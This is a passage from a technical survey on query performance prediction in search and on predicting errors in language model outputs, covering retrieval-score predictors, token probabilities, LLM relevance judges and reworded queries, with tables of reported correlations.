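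Using a language model in the predictor did not solve the problem. BERT-QPP uses BERT to compare the query with the top document, and it learns from queries with known results. On the web passages, its average correlation was 0.42 for word-matching systems but less than 0.05 for neural ones, compared with 0.53 and 0.24 for the other post-retrieval predictors. On the news collection, which it had not trained on, BERT-QPP also did considerably worse than the other predictors.

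The scores themselves may be part of the problem. Datta, Ganguly and colleagues (2022), in *A Relative Information Gain-based Query Performance Prediction Framework with Generated Query Variants*, point out that neural systems often use functions that confine scores to a short range, such as −1 to 1. In their comparison, NQC values for neural systems fell within a much smaller range than those for a word-matching system. This makes good and bad queries harder to tell apart when scores are compressed unevenly, because an excellent match can get almost the same score as a fairly good one. A short range alone does no harm, since dividing every score by 100 wouldn't change a correlation.

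Neural retrieval also has no obvious collection score. A word-matching system can score a million documents as one long text because it uses only word counts, but a network that processes a few hundred words at a time can't. Researchers who apply NQC to dense retrieval have to choose a substitute, which may not correct for the same thing.

### New collections and newer retrievers

Chifu, Déjean and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction*, compared ten predictors on four collections, with six set-ups that included BM25, SPLADE and ColBERT. For BM25, the Pearson correlations with nDCG were:

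| Predictor | News | Government pages | General web | Web passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIG | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| NQC | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Standard deviation without the division | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.18 | −0.12 |

The search system is the same in every column, so changing the collection was enough to make WIG and NQC useless. Dividing by the collection score did not clearly help, possibly because these queries were all short topic titles, so there were few differences in length to correct.

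Chifu and colleagues' result for web passages is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.62 that Faggioli and colleagues found for NQC and BM25 on passages from the same source. Chifu and colleagues used 97 queries instead of 43 and a version of nDCG that isn't limited to the first ten results. Settings such as the number of scores used may also have differed. A published correlation for NQC is a poor guide to how well it will predict in another experiment, even with the same search system.

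Chifu and colleagues conclude that the collection matters much more than the search system, because differences between collections account for about 41% of the variation in the correlations and differences between search systems for about 2.5%. But they calculated WIG and NQC from BM25's scores even when the results came from SPLADE or ColBERT. On news, NQC calculated this way correlated at 0.30 with SPLADE's success and 0.16 with ColBERT's. This suggests that queries that are hard for BM25 are often hard for other systems too, but it doesn't show whether SPLADE's or ColBERT's own scores would have predicted their failures.

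They also reverse the original explanation of NQC, taking a narrow spread as the sign of a good query. Their own results support the original explanation, because the correlations on news and government pages are clearly positive.

A more recent study did use each system's own scores. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, tested 11 retrievers on 28 datasets and counted a search as successful if at least one of the first 25 results was relevant. They compared the top score, which many applications use as a measure of confidence, with several measures of spread. The simplest is the gap between the first score and the 25th. The table shows the AUROC of the top score, followed by that of the gap:

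| Retriever | Ordinary searches | Questions with time conditions | Questions that need reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.701, 0.695 | 0.472, 0.526 | 0.611, 0.622 |
| BGE (dense) | 0.749, 0.805 | 0.626, 0.701 | 0.538, 0.608 |
| Qwen (dense) | 0.698, 0.787 | 0.536, 0.661 | 0.571, 0.653 |
| ReasonIR (dense, trained for reasoning) | 0.621, 0.626 | 0.544, 0.638 | 0.520, 0.611 |

Dense retrievers give high scores to documents on the right subject, even if a document breaks a condition in the question, such as the year. The top score therefore predicted failure little better than guessing on questions that need reasoning. The gap between the top score and lower ones predicted it better, because documents that only match the subject tend to have similar scores, while a document that meets every condition may score well above the rest.

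The choice among the measures of spread made little difference for the dense retrievers. With BM25, NQC reached 0.602 on the questions with time conditions, compared with 0.526 for the gap. This version of NQC divides by the average of the top scores because there is no collection score. The study shows that an uncorrected top score is unreliable, but it did not include WIG, so it did not test whether high scores are informative when compared with a baseline.

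Spread thus has some use for neural retrieval. On ordinary searches, the gap worked better for most of the dense retrievers than for BM25, which is more encouraging than the 2023 results. However, finding one relevant document in 25 is a looser test than nDCG@10. On reasoning questions, the gap's AUROCs for the dense retrievers and ReasonIR are also only 0.2 to 0.3 when converted to tau's scale.

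*Projection-Displacement based Query Performance Prediction for Embedded Space of Dense Retrievers* (Datta, Faggioli and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) presents a predictor designed specifically for dense retrieval. It assumes that some of the top documents are relevant, uses the numbers that represent them to define a smaller space, and recalculates the scores there. The results are probably coherent if the scores barely change, but may be about different things if the scores change a lot. The method mostly outperformed earlier predictors on news and web passages. But because it starts from the top documents, it could be wrong about a coherent list on the wrong subject, as the clarity score was with the MCI query.

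### Token probabilities and answer length

A language model writes an answer one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the question and the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities gives the sequence probability, which is the chance of producing exactly that answer. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

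Perplexity is 1 if the model was certain of every token and rises with uncertainty. Token entropy also takes into account the tokens the model did not choose. It applies the formula for semantic entropy to all possible next tokens at each position, so it is low when one token has nearly all the probability.

None of these measures was designed to detect wrong answers, and length affects them in different ways. Suppose a model answers a question about when a bridge opened, and the year is a single token:

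| Answer | Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the year, unsure of it | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.33 | 0.30 |
| A 20-token sentence, unsure of the year | 0.99 for 19 tokens, 0.30 for the year | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.30 |
| A 20-token sentence, sure of the year | 0.90 for 19 tokens, 0.99 for the year | 0.13 | 1.11 | 0.90 |

The first two answers contain the same guess, but perplexity drops from 3.33 to 1.07 because the second answer averages it with 19 easy tokens. In the third answer, the model gives the year a probability close to 1 and gives lower probabilities to the words around it. By both sequence probability and perplexity, this answer looks more doubtful than the second. The lowest token probability identifies the guess in this example, but in a long answer an unusual word choice could produce an equally low value.

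Search researchers face a similar problem with long queries. Sequence probability makes no correction for length, perplexity divides by the number of tokens, and WIG divides by the square root of the number of query words. The right correction depends on how strongly the extra words are related to success, so no single correction is right in every case.

In tests by Tan and colleagues, the average token probability was fairly good at detecting errors that varied between samples, but little better than guessing when the model repeated the same error every time.

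### How further training changes the probabilities

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. They then train it to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer and solve problems. This second stage can change what the model's token probabilities mean.

Suppose a model can't tell the questions in some group apart. The obvious answer is right for 70% of them, and one other answer is right for the rest. Pretraining penalizes the model by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest if the model gives the obvious answer a probability of 0.7, which matches how often that answer is right.

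Now suppose that further training gives the model one point for each right answer. If it gives the obvious answer with probability *p*, its average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is highest when *p* is 1, so training pushes the model to give the obvious answer every time, and the probability no longer reflects the 30% chance of being wrong. If this also happens on questions where the obvious answer is right 95% of the time, both groups end up with probabilities near 1, which harms the ranking of answers as well as calibration. The effect is usually less extreme because developers often limit how far the model can move from its pretrained behaviour.

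*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that show this kind of concentration. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) studied the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, and found that alignment training reduced it by a factor of two to five, and by up to ten at the start of an answer. *How Language Models Fail* also cites Devic and colleagues (2025), who found that the length of a model's written reasoning can serve as a measure of confidence, and that training a model to reason changes how this length relates to accuracy.

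A developer who switches to a newly trained version of a model is therefore in much the same position as a search engineer who replaces BM25 with a dense retriever. The old predictor will still run because the new system supplies scores in the same format, but only a new test can show whether it still predicts failure.

### Uncertainty while a model reasons

Many models now write long reasoning before the final answer, which gives a predictor hundreds or thousands of token probabilities. Thoria and colleagues tested whether the early part of this reasoning is more informative than the whole. For each token, they calculated five measures of uncertainty, including entropy and the gap between the two most probable tokens. They took the average and maximum of each measure over the first 128 tokens, the first 256 and so on up to 2,048, and trained a simple classifier on these values to predict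 wrong answers.

The main results cover 23 combinations of model and test questions in mathematics, science and programming. In 14 of them, some early part of the reasoning predicted failure better than the full text did. Thoria and colleagues call this committed failure, because the model seems to settle on a wrong approach early, and the remaining tokens then add mostly noise. In the other nine, the full text generally predicted failure at least as well as any early part, a pattern they call persistent uncertainty.

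The evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is weaker than it looks from these counts. Thoria and colleagues classified a combination as committed only if an early part did better, so all 14 were bound to show an early advantage. They also chose the best of several cut-offs, which favours the early parts. The average advantage was 0.013 on PR-AUC, a 0-to-1 measure of how well a classifier finds failures. Only a few combinations showed an advantage clearly larger than chance.

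The results are more useful as a warning that a predictor may not transfer between models or question sets. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, had persistent uncertainty on school mathematics and committed failures on competition mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite pattern. The best part of the reasoning to examine therefore depends on both the model and the questions. In two combinations of model and question set that the researchers left out of the main results, the classifier did worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.40. One of these models rarely failed and the other failed on most questions, so the method seems to need a moderate failure rate.

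Thoria and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on the same model and the same set of questions, so their results don't show how well the classifiers would do on unfamiliar questions. Other trained predictors have had mixed results. Probes on hidden states carried over from one kind of factual question to another but failed on mathematics, and BERT-QPP did poorly on news after training on web passages. Perplexity needs no training and can be calculated for any model whose token probabilities are available. But someone still has to choose a threshold for predicting failure, and that threshold may not carry over either.

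Models tend to write more when they are failing, so a classifier that uses the full text can partly detect length rather than uncertainty. To reduce this effect, the researchers removed everything after the final answer. Without this step, the full-text predictions did little to help decide which questions needed further checking.

On 198 graduate-level science questions, Thoria and colleagues compared their token measures, taken from one answer, with agreement among 15 sampled answers. Across three models, agreement had a PR-AUC of about 0.78, against 0.42 for the token measures. Combining the two added 0.03 to 0.05, which could be due to chance. Token measures take much less computation, but not every company provides the probabilities they require. At the time of the tests, probabilities were available for only the 20 most probable tokens at each step from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and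 for no tokens from Claude models.

### Correcting answer probabilities by a baseline

Retrieval scores can be on a different scale for every query, which NQC's division is meant to correct. Token probabilities always add up to 1 at each step, so they need that correction less. WIG's comparison with a baseline may be more useful, because an answer can be probable for reasons unrelated to the question.

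Language model researchers already use baselines this way, though for other purposes. Holtzman and colleagues choose among answers by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a generic prompt. This correction has the same form as WIG, because dividing probabilities corresponds to subtracting their logarithms. To predict whether retrieval will improve an answer, Dado and colleagues take the highest token entropy in an answer written without retrieved documents and subtract the highest in an answer written with them. Their trained predictors do better than this difference.

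The bridge example shows how a baseline might help to detect errors. Suppose we ask the model the same question without naming the bridge, and measure the probability of the same answer again. The corrected score is the sum, over all the tokens, of

ln(probability with the full question ÷ probability with the generic question)

If the words around the year are equally probable in both cases, they add zero to the score. Say the year has a probability of 0.01 when the model has no information about which bridge we mean. The two answers with an uncertain year then both score ln(0.30 ÷ 0.01), or 3.4, however long they are. The answer with a confident year scores ln(0.99 ÷ 0.01), or 4.6. This ranks the answers correctly, which neither sequence probability nor perplexity did.

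But, as with the poets born in London, the correction also penalizes answers that are likely in advance. If a model answers a yes-or-no question with 99% confidence and the baseline probability is 50%, the corrected score is only 0.68, far below the guessed year's score. It would therefore make sense to compare scores only among questions with similar kinds of answer, such as dates. The model would also have to process every answer a second time, which removes part of the advantage of using numbers it has already produced.

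## Predicting by judging the output: generated relevance judgments and model self-evaluation

Clarity, WIG and NQC each reduce a result list to one score without deciding whether any document is relevant. From an NQC of 0.46, an engineer can't tell which documents are bad, or whether to expect an average precision of 0.2 or 0.6. Language models have made a more direct approach practical, in which a model labels each document in the results as relevant or not and a program computes the expected average precision from the labels.

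### Labelling the results

Meng, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Query Performance Prediction using Relevance Judgments Generated by Large Language Models* and called it QPP-GenRE. The language model receives the query and one document at a time, and labels each document "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". QPP-GenRE then treats these labels as human judgments. The same labels work for any measure, whereas predictors such as BERT-QPP need separate training for each one.

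Suppose a search for "lead pipes water" returns five documents, and people would judge the second and fourth relevant. The reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, is 0.5. Precision, the share of documents that are relevant, is 0.4. For nDCG, each relevant document earns credit that depends on its rank, and we divide the total by the most that any ordering could earn. In the version that Meng and colleagues use, the first five ranks earn 1, 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. This list earns 1.5 out of a possible 2, so its nDCG is 0.75. A single wrong label has these effects:

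| Labels | Reciprocal rank | Precision | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Document 1 wrongly labelled relevant | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Document 5 wrongly labelled relevant | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Document 2 wrongly labelled irrelevant | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If document 1 is the article on who will lead the water company, wrongly labelling it relevant doubles the predicted reciprocal rank. The same mistake at rank 5 doesn't change that measure. In either case, someone can find the mistake by reading the labels, but couldn't find it from a single predicted score.

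Measures such as nDCG and AP also depend on relevant documents further down the list or missing from it. If the collection contained three more relevant documents, the best possible top five would score 3.56, and the true nDCG in the example would be 1.5 ÷ 3.56, or 0.42. Having a language model read millions of documents for each query is impractical, so QPP-GenRE labels the top 200 and assumes that they include every relevant document. The prediction will be too high if the search missed most of the relevant documents.

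### How well the labels predict

Meng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, on human relevance judgments for 6,980 queries. They tested it on the TREC Deep Learning tracks of 2019 to 2022, which use short web passages. The table gives Pearson correlations for BM25's results. "Best earlier" is the best of 13 older predictors for each year.

| Year (queries) | Reciprocal rank: BERT-QPP | Reciprocal rank: QPP-GenRE | nDCG: BERT-QPP | nDCG: best earlier | nDCG: QPP-GenRE |
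|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (43) | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 2020 (54) | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 2021 (53) | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 2022 (76) | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

On reciprocal rank, QPP-GenRE roughly doubled BERT-QPP's correlation every year. On nDCG, its advantage was large in two years and almost disappeared in the other two. The 0.62 in 2020 came from a predictor that uses only the spread of the retrieval scores. QPP-GenRE also worked on ANCE, a dense retriever. Its nDCG correlations there were 0.71 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020, compared with 0.22 and 0.14 for BERT-QPP.

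Much of the improvement comes from splitting the task into separate judgments. When Meng and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the top ten passages together and asked for one score, the score's correlations with reciprocal rank ranged from −0.24 to 0.01. After they fine-tuned the model to produce that score, the correlations still ranged only from −0.04 to 0.23.

The individual labels were not very accurate. On the 2019 data, QPP-GenRE found 752 of the 2,501 passages that people had judged relevant, and 42% of the passages it labelled relevant were not. Its predictions could still have a correlation of 0.72 with nDCG, because mistakes that affect all queries about equally don't change how the queries rank. Such mistakes do change the predicted values, and most of its predictions of reciprocal rank were too low.

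Labelling ten passages took about 0.45 seconds per query and labelling 200 took 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for BERT-QPP. A model that can label documents could also reorder them, but Meng and colleagues argue that using it only for prediction can still be useful because the best rerankers of the time were much slower. One based on GPT-4 needed about 32 seconds to reorder 100 documents, so a faster model's labels could help decide when to use it.

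### Rerankers that grade their own rankings

A reranker built on a language model might be able to predict its own success without a separate judge. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?*, using Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model was given BM25's top 100 passages for a query and generated a new ranking. The queries came from the same four TREC tracks.

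One of their methods applies the idea behind semantic entropy to rankings. The model produces its main ranking without randomness and 20 more with randomness, and a program measures how well they agree. The definition of agreement depends on the measure being predicted. For precision, it is the share of passages that two top tens have in common. For reciprocal rank, it depends on where the main ranking's first passage appears in each of the others. If that passage comes first in ten of them and second in the other ten, the score is 0.75.

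Guo and colleagues compared agreement with QPP-GenRE without fine-tuning. The table gives Spearman correlations, with calibration errors in brackets:

| Reranker | nDCG: labels | nDCG: agreement | Precision: labels | Precision: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 (0.39) | 0.34 (0.18) | 0.44 (0.50) | 0.38 (0.17) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.29 (0.20) | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.40 (0.15) | 0.42 (0.17) |
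| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.37 (0.21) | 0.37 (0.16) | 0.55 (0.25) | 0.42 (0.16) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.30 (0.21) | 0.39 (0.15) | 0.54 (0.25) | 0.45 (0.17) |

Labels predicted precision better for three of the four models, while agreement was at least as good for nDCG and usually better calibrated. Guo and colleagues suggest that the judge wrongly approves more passages further down the list, which affects nDCG but not precision in the top ten. Agreement can be low even when a model ranks well, because if 40 of the 100 passages are relevant, the model can produce a different but excellent top ten every time. Agreement can also be high because a model repeats the same mistake in all 20 rankings.

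Agreement also overestimated nDCG. For the largest model, agreement averaged 0.70 and actual nDCG averaged 0.56, and this gap accounts for nearly all of the calibration error of 0.15. Subtracting a constant would therefore help, but the right constant varies between query sets. The calibration error was 0.09 on the 2019 queries and 0.24 on the 2022 queries.

Prompting the rerankers to state their confidence worked much worse. They gave most queries a confidence above 0.8, and larger models did no better. Guo and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 of its own rankings. They tested two versions: Verb-Num, which outputs a single number after the ranking, and Verb-List, which outputs a 1 or a 0 for each of the top ten passages. On the TREC queries, Verb-Num had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 and Verb-List 0.55. Labelling without training reached 0.40, or 0.49 with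 Qwen3-32B, a stronger reasoning model, as the judge. Splitting the prediction into separate judgments helped calibration here too, with a calibration error of 0.19 for Verb-List and 0.39 for Verb-Num. Both versions add only a few tokens to the output.

### Models that grade their own answers

For a short answer, the equivalent of labelling one document is P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes an answer, then rereads the question and answer and classifies the answer as true or false. The probability it gives to "True" is its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that this worked better if the model first saw several other answers it had sampled for the same question. Tan and colleagues found that P(True) is weaker on errors that the model repeats every time.

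In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate model, called a verifier, to estimate whether a new solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. They sampled many solutions to each problem, labelled each one by whether its final answer was right, and trained the verifier on these labels.

Long answers are rarely simply right or wrong, so in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict scores between 0 and 1. They took the term "performance prediction" from search research. Their 11 datasets include summaries, translations, computer code and medical answers, and each score comes from comparing the model's output with a reference. They compared two approaches, both using Llama 3.2 11B, which also wrote most of the outputs. In the first, a simple regression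 predicted the score from the agreement among three outputs or from the model's stated confidence. In the second, Llama acted as a judge, estimating the score of a new output after seeing up to 16 scored examples.

The regression's typical error was 0.14 to 0.16, depending on the feature used, and the judge's was 0.22 to 0.23. For most measures, the judge's estimates barely correlated with the true scores. Hsu and colleagues also asked for ranges that should contain the true score 95% of the time. The best regression's ranges contained it about 79% of the time, and the judge's only about 44%.

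They report that the regression needs only 16 training examples, but a predictor can have a small error just by learning the typical score. The average error was 0.17 with both four and 16 examples, and four are hardly enough to learn how agreement relates to quality. The fluency scores for summaries hardly varied, so the regression's error was 0.02 whichever feature it used. The judge, which hadn't learned the typical score, was wrong by 0.32 to 0.36. The results on the accuracy of biographies are better evidence that agreement predicts quality, because the error was 0.21 with a measure of shared wording among the outputs and 0.33 with the least useful features.

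Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) modelled their *LLM Performance Predictors* for content moderation on query performance prediction in search. In their system, a language model decides whether a text or video breaks a particular rule, or replies that the evidence is inconclusive or that the rule doesn't settle the case. A second, much simpler model then predicts whether the decision is correct, using the token probabilities, the language model's stated confidence and whether it gave one of the two inconclusive replies. These replies also help determine the next step, since unclear evidence needs an experienced reviewer and an unclear rule needs rewriting.

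With about 3,500 labelled training cases, the second model predicted errors on text better than any single token measure for all seven language models tested. AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.93 for GPT-4o-mini but stayed at about 0.90 for GPT-4o. On videos, with about 800 training cases, the second model improved AUROC for only three of nine language models. Each video test contained just 45 errors, so small differences in AUROC are unreliable.

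Bachar and colleagues also report large savings. For GPT-4o-mini on text, they put the cost at $38, compared with $127 for always trusting the model. But their formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice, because it adds a cost for every error missed and also subtracts one for every error caught. The published scores imply that about 100 of the 148 cases sent to human reviewers were errors. A review costs 64% as much as an error, so if we count each cost once, the total is about the same as for always trusting the model. The second model was still far more selective than the best token measure, which sent 331 cases to reviewers to catch about 113 errors.

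### When the judge shares the system's errors

The main objection to all these methods is that they are circular, since a judge with the same blind spots as the system will approve the system's errors. The extreme case in search is a reranker that judges its own ranking. Suppose it gives five documents scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, sorts them by score, and labels every document above 0.5 as relevant. The three documents labeled relevant must come first, so reciprocal rank, AP and nDCG all equal 1, whatever a person would think of the results.

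In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured how far this bias extends. They turned eight rerankers from three families into judges, and each judge rated BM25 alone and BM25 followed by each reranker. The judges rated their own reranker highest, then others in the same family. The bias also crossed families, since judges that don't write out their reasoning preferred other rerankers that don't over the family that does.

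A reranker can nevertheless be a good judge of a different kind of system. Meng and colleagues used RankLLaMA, one of these rerankers, in QPP-GenRE to judge BM25's results. Its correlation with nDCG was 0.79 in both 2019 and 2020, higher than fine-tuned LLaMA-7B's. The comparison somewhat favors RankLLaMA, which had more training data and was reported at its best threshold. Meng and colleagues did not test QPP-GenRE on rankings produced by language models, where circularity is a greater risk. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) lists the size of judges' bias towards such rankers as an open question. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes a run at TREC 2024 that consistently scored higher with automatic judgments than with human ones.

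Errors can also pass from a judge to the models trained on its labels. Guo and colleagues had few human labels for their training queries, so they added labels from Qwen3-32B, which tends to approve too many passages. Verb-Num's calibration error was 0.09 on test queries labeled mostly by Qwen3-32B, but 0.39 on the TREC queries, which had human judgments. The queries also differed, but Guo and colleagues attribute Verb-Num's overconfidence to the labels.

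Using a different model as the judge helps only if the two models make different mistakes. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B rarely repeated Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. But Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Multiple-choice questions offer few ways to be wrong, which may explain part of the difference from Tan and colleagues' result. But Kim and colleagues also found that the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when different companies had made the models, much as search systems had failed together in the 2003 workshop.

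A judge can lose most of its value if it shares the model's errors. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge approves 72 of the correct answers. If the judge also approves two of the 20 wrong answers, two of the 74 approved answers are wrong, or 3%. If it approves 12 of the wrong answers because it would have made the same mistakes, 12 of the 84 approved answers are wrong, or 14%, which is only modestly better than the 20% error rate without the judge.

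People can check a sample of the judge's decisions to estimate how often it is wrong, then use that estimate to correct an average score. That correction doesn't identify the bad approvals that nobody checked. Hsu and colleagues also cite a result by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is about as accurate as the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

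Training the judge on human labels has better support, at least in search. Meng's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Agentic Workflows for Information Access*, continued the work on QPP-GenRE. In it, a 3-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on human judgments predicted BM25's nDCG better than a 70-billion-parameter Llama given only two examples. The correlations were 0.71 against 0.53 in 2019, and 0.51 against 0.48 in 2022. But in Guo and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning QPP-GenRE on human labels improved its correlations but worsened its calibration. Labels may also help less with factual answers. They can train a judge to apply people's standard of relevance to any passage, but to detect a false birth year, the judge needs the correct one, either learned in training or found in a source.

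### Comparing results with good and bad references

Some search predictors use another comparison that might help to judge answers. A method called UEF builds a reference list that is probably good and measures how closely the actual results resemble it. RLS, a later method, also uses lists that are probably bad, and it gives results a high score if they resemble the good lists and differ from the bad ones.

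Meng and colleagues tested both methods with NQC as the underlying predictor. For BM25 scored by reciprocal rank, RLS raised NQC's correlation from 0.19 to 0.27 in 2019 and from 0.15 to 0.29 in 2020, but made almost no difference in the next two years. For ANCE scored by nDCG, it lowered the correlation from 0.55 to 0.47 and from 0.41 to 0.33.

Language model researchers already use similar contrasts. The probe by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compares a question's hidden state with the averages for questions the model got right and wrong. In *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), Li and colleagues choose words that a large model finds much more probable than a small one does. To apply the idea to whole answers, we could have a model write one careful answer and one deliberately wrong but plausible answer, then check which of them the original answer matches. For the capital of Australia, the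 possible outcomes include:

| Situation | Good reference | Bad reference | Original answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the capital | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | Right |
| The model knows it but makes a slip | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | Wrong |
| The model believes it is Sydney | Sydney | Melbourne | Sydney | Right |
| Same belief, good reference from an encyclopedia | Canberra | Melbourne | Sydney | Wrong |

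The method catches the slip in the second row, but ordinary sampling would probably catch it too. In the third row, the model's false belief determines both the answer and the good reference, so the method misses the error. Search references can fail in the same way. If a program builds the good list from the top results for "Multiport Communications Interface", that list will also be about communications hardware, and the results will match it closely. The last row avoids the problem only because its good reference comes from outside the model. The bad reference adds nothing there.

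Bad references might be more useful for long answers, where a judge has to decide how good an answer is rather than whether it is right. The judge in Hsu and colleagues' tests had seen scored examples, but they came from other questions. A good and a bad answer to the same question would show more directly what high-scoring and low-scoring answers look like. To test whether this helps, researchers could compare a judge that sees such a pair with one that sees two ordinary samples, which would take about the same computation.

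## Rewording the query: whether predictors measure the system or only the question's difficulty

A search can go badly because the collection has little on the subject or because the searcher chose the wrong words. Rewording the query can fix only the second problem. Most tests of search predictors use one query for each topic, so they can't show which problem a predictor detects. A predictor could correlate well with search quality just by recognizing hard subjects. To check for this, researchers must test it on many wordings of the same information need.

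### Many wordings of one need

The TREC-9 Query Track provided an early set of reworded queries. Six research groups wrote 1,804 different queries for 50 topics, or about 36 per topic. Across all the queries, Cronen-Townsend and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.39 between the clarity score and AP. Within a single topic, the correlation averaged only 0.247, and for a few topics it was negative.

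Average IDF showed the opposite pattern. It was nearly useless across all the queries but did much better within topics, though still not as well as clarity. This may be because some subjects have rarer vocabulary than others, which makes average IDF hard to compare between topics. Pooling topics can therefore make a predictor look worse than it is, as well as better.

The most thorough test came from Thomas, Scholer and colleagues (2017), in *Tasks, Queries, and Rankers in Pre-Retrieval Performance Prediction*. They used 100 topics with an average of 58 wordings each, and ran the queries on five word-matching search systems. This gave them 28,869 combinations of topic, wording and system. They then compared six pre-retrieval predictors, including the word-count measures that Hauff had tested, with the AP of each search and with the median AP for the topic. The Pearson correlations were:

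| Predictor | With the AP of each search | With the topic's median AP |
|---|---|---|
| MaxSCQ | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| MaxVAR | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Average number of word meanings | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| MaxIDF | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Average word length | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Number of words | −0.04 | −0.05 |

Although each predictor was calculated from one particular wording, five of the six were slightly better at predicting how hard the topic was than how well that wording would do. This alone is weak evidence, because the topic's difficulty was measured by a median, which is less noisy than a single result and so tends to correlate better with anything related to it.

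The stronger evidence comes from holding the topic and the search system constant, so that only the wording varies. MaxSCQ's average correlation then fell from 0.42 to 0.17, though it was still the best of the six predictors. Thomas and colleagues also fitted a model of AP that included the topic, the system and all the predictors. They measured each factor's contribution with partial eta squared, which is the variation the factor explains as a share of that variation plus the variation the whole model leaves unexplained. This share was 0.61 for the topic, 0.02 for MaxSCQ, 0.01 for the search system and at most 0.001 for any other predictor.

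AP varies less within a topic than between topics, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even when a predictor works equally well. Another of their tests suggests that this doesn't fully explain the lower correlations within topics. They checked how often each predictor picked the wording with the higher AP in 916,371 pairs of wordings for the same topic and system. The best predictors were right 54% of the time, equivalent to a tau of 0.08. Even when the two APs differed by at least 0.2, the best predictor, MaxVAR, was right only 63% of the time.

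The study didn't cover post-retrieval methods, which might do better. The correlation of 0.42 is also less certain than it would be with 28,869 independent results, because the results come from just 100 topics. If we count each topic as one observation, the true correlation could be from about 0.24 to 0.57.

A correlation is a single number for a whole set of queries, which makes it hard to trace errors to the topic, the wording or the system. In 2022 Faggioli, Zendel and colleagues proposed the scaled mean absolute rank error (sMARE) instead. They rank the queries by true AP and by predicted score, divide the difference between each query's two ranks by the number of queries, and average the results. If a predictor swaps the second and third of four queries, those two each have an error of 0.25, the others have none, and sMARE is 0.125.

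Because each query has its own error, researchers can use analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in errors comes from each factor. But a rank-based error doesn't by itself remove the effect of difficulty, because a predictor that recognizes hard topics will still have small errors when the queries come from different topics.

### Disturbing the documents or the query

Researchers can also make small changes and measure how much the results change. In *Measuring Ranked List Robustness for Query Performance Prediction*, Zhou and Croft changed the documents, using a method they had introduced in 2006. The idea came from searches of scanned or transcribed text, where recognition errors corrupt some words. Search methods that found better results also tended to be less affected by the errors.

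Their method takes the top 50 documents and makes a copy of each, replacing the count of each query word with a random number whose average is the original count. A word that occurs twice in a document is missing from about 14% of its copies, while a word that occurs ten times is almost never missing. The system then ranks the copies. The robustness score is the Spearman correlation between the new order and the old one, averaged over 100 repetitions.

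The score's Pearson correlations with AP were mostly better than clarity's, and combining the two usually helped:

| Test set | Robustness | Clarity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-4 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| News, 2004 Robust track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Government web pages, 2004 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Government web pages, 2005 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

For searches that seek one named page, the correlations were negative, at −0.370 and −0.160. Zhou and Croft explain that a high score means several documents stay near the top when the text changes. This is a good sign if many documents are relevant, but if only one page is right, the others can outrank it.

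The robustness score can also help identify the kind of search. A simple threshold correctly classified 125 of 150 searches about a subject and 200 of 252 searches for a named page. But the subject searches used one query per topic, so the results don't show whether the score could be used to choose between two wordings.

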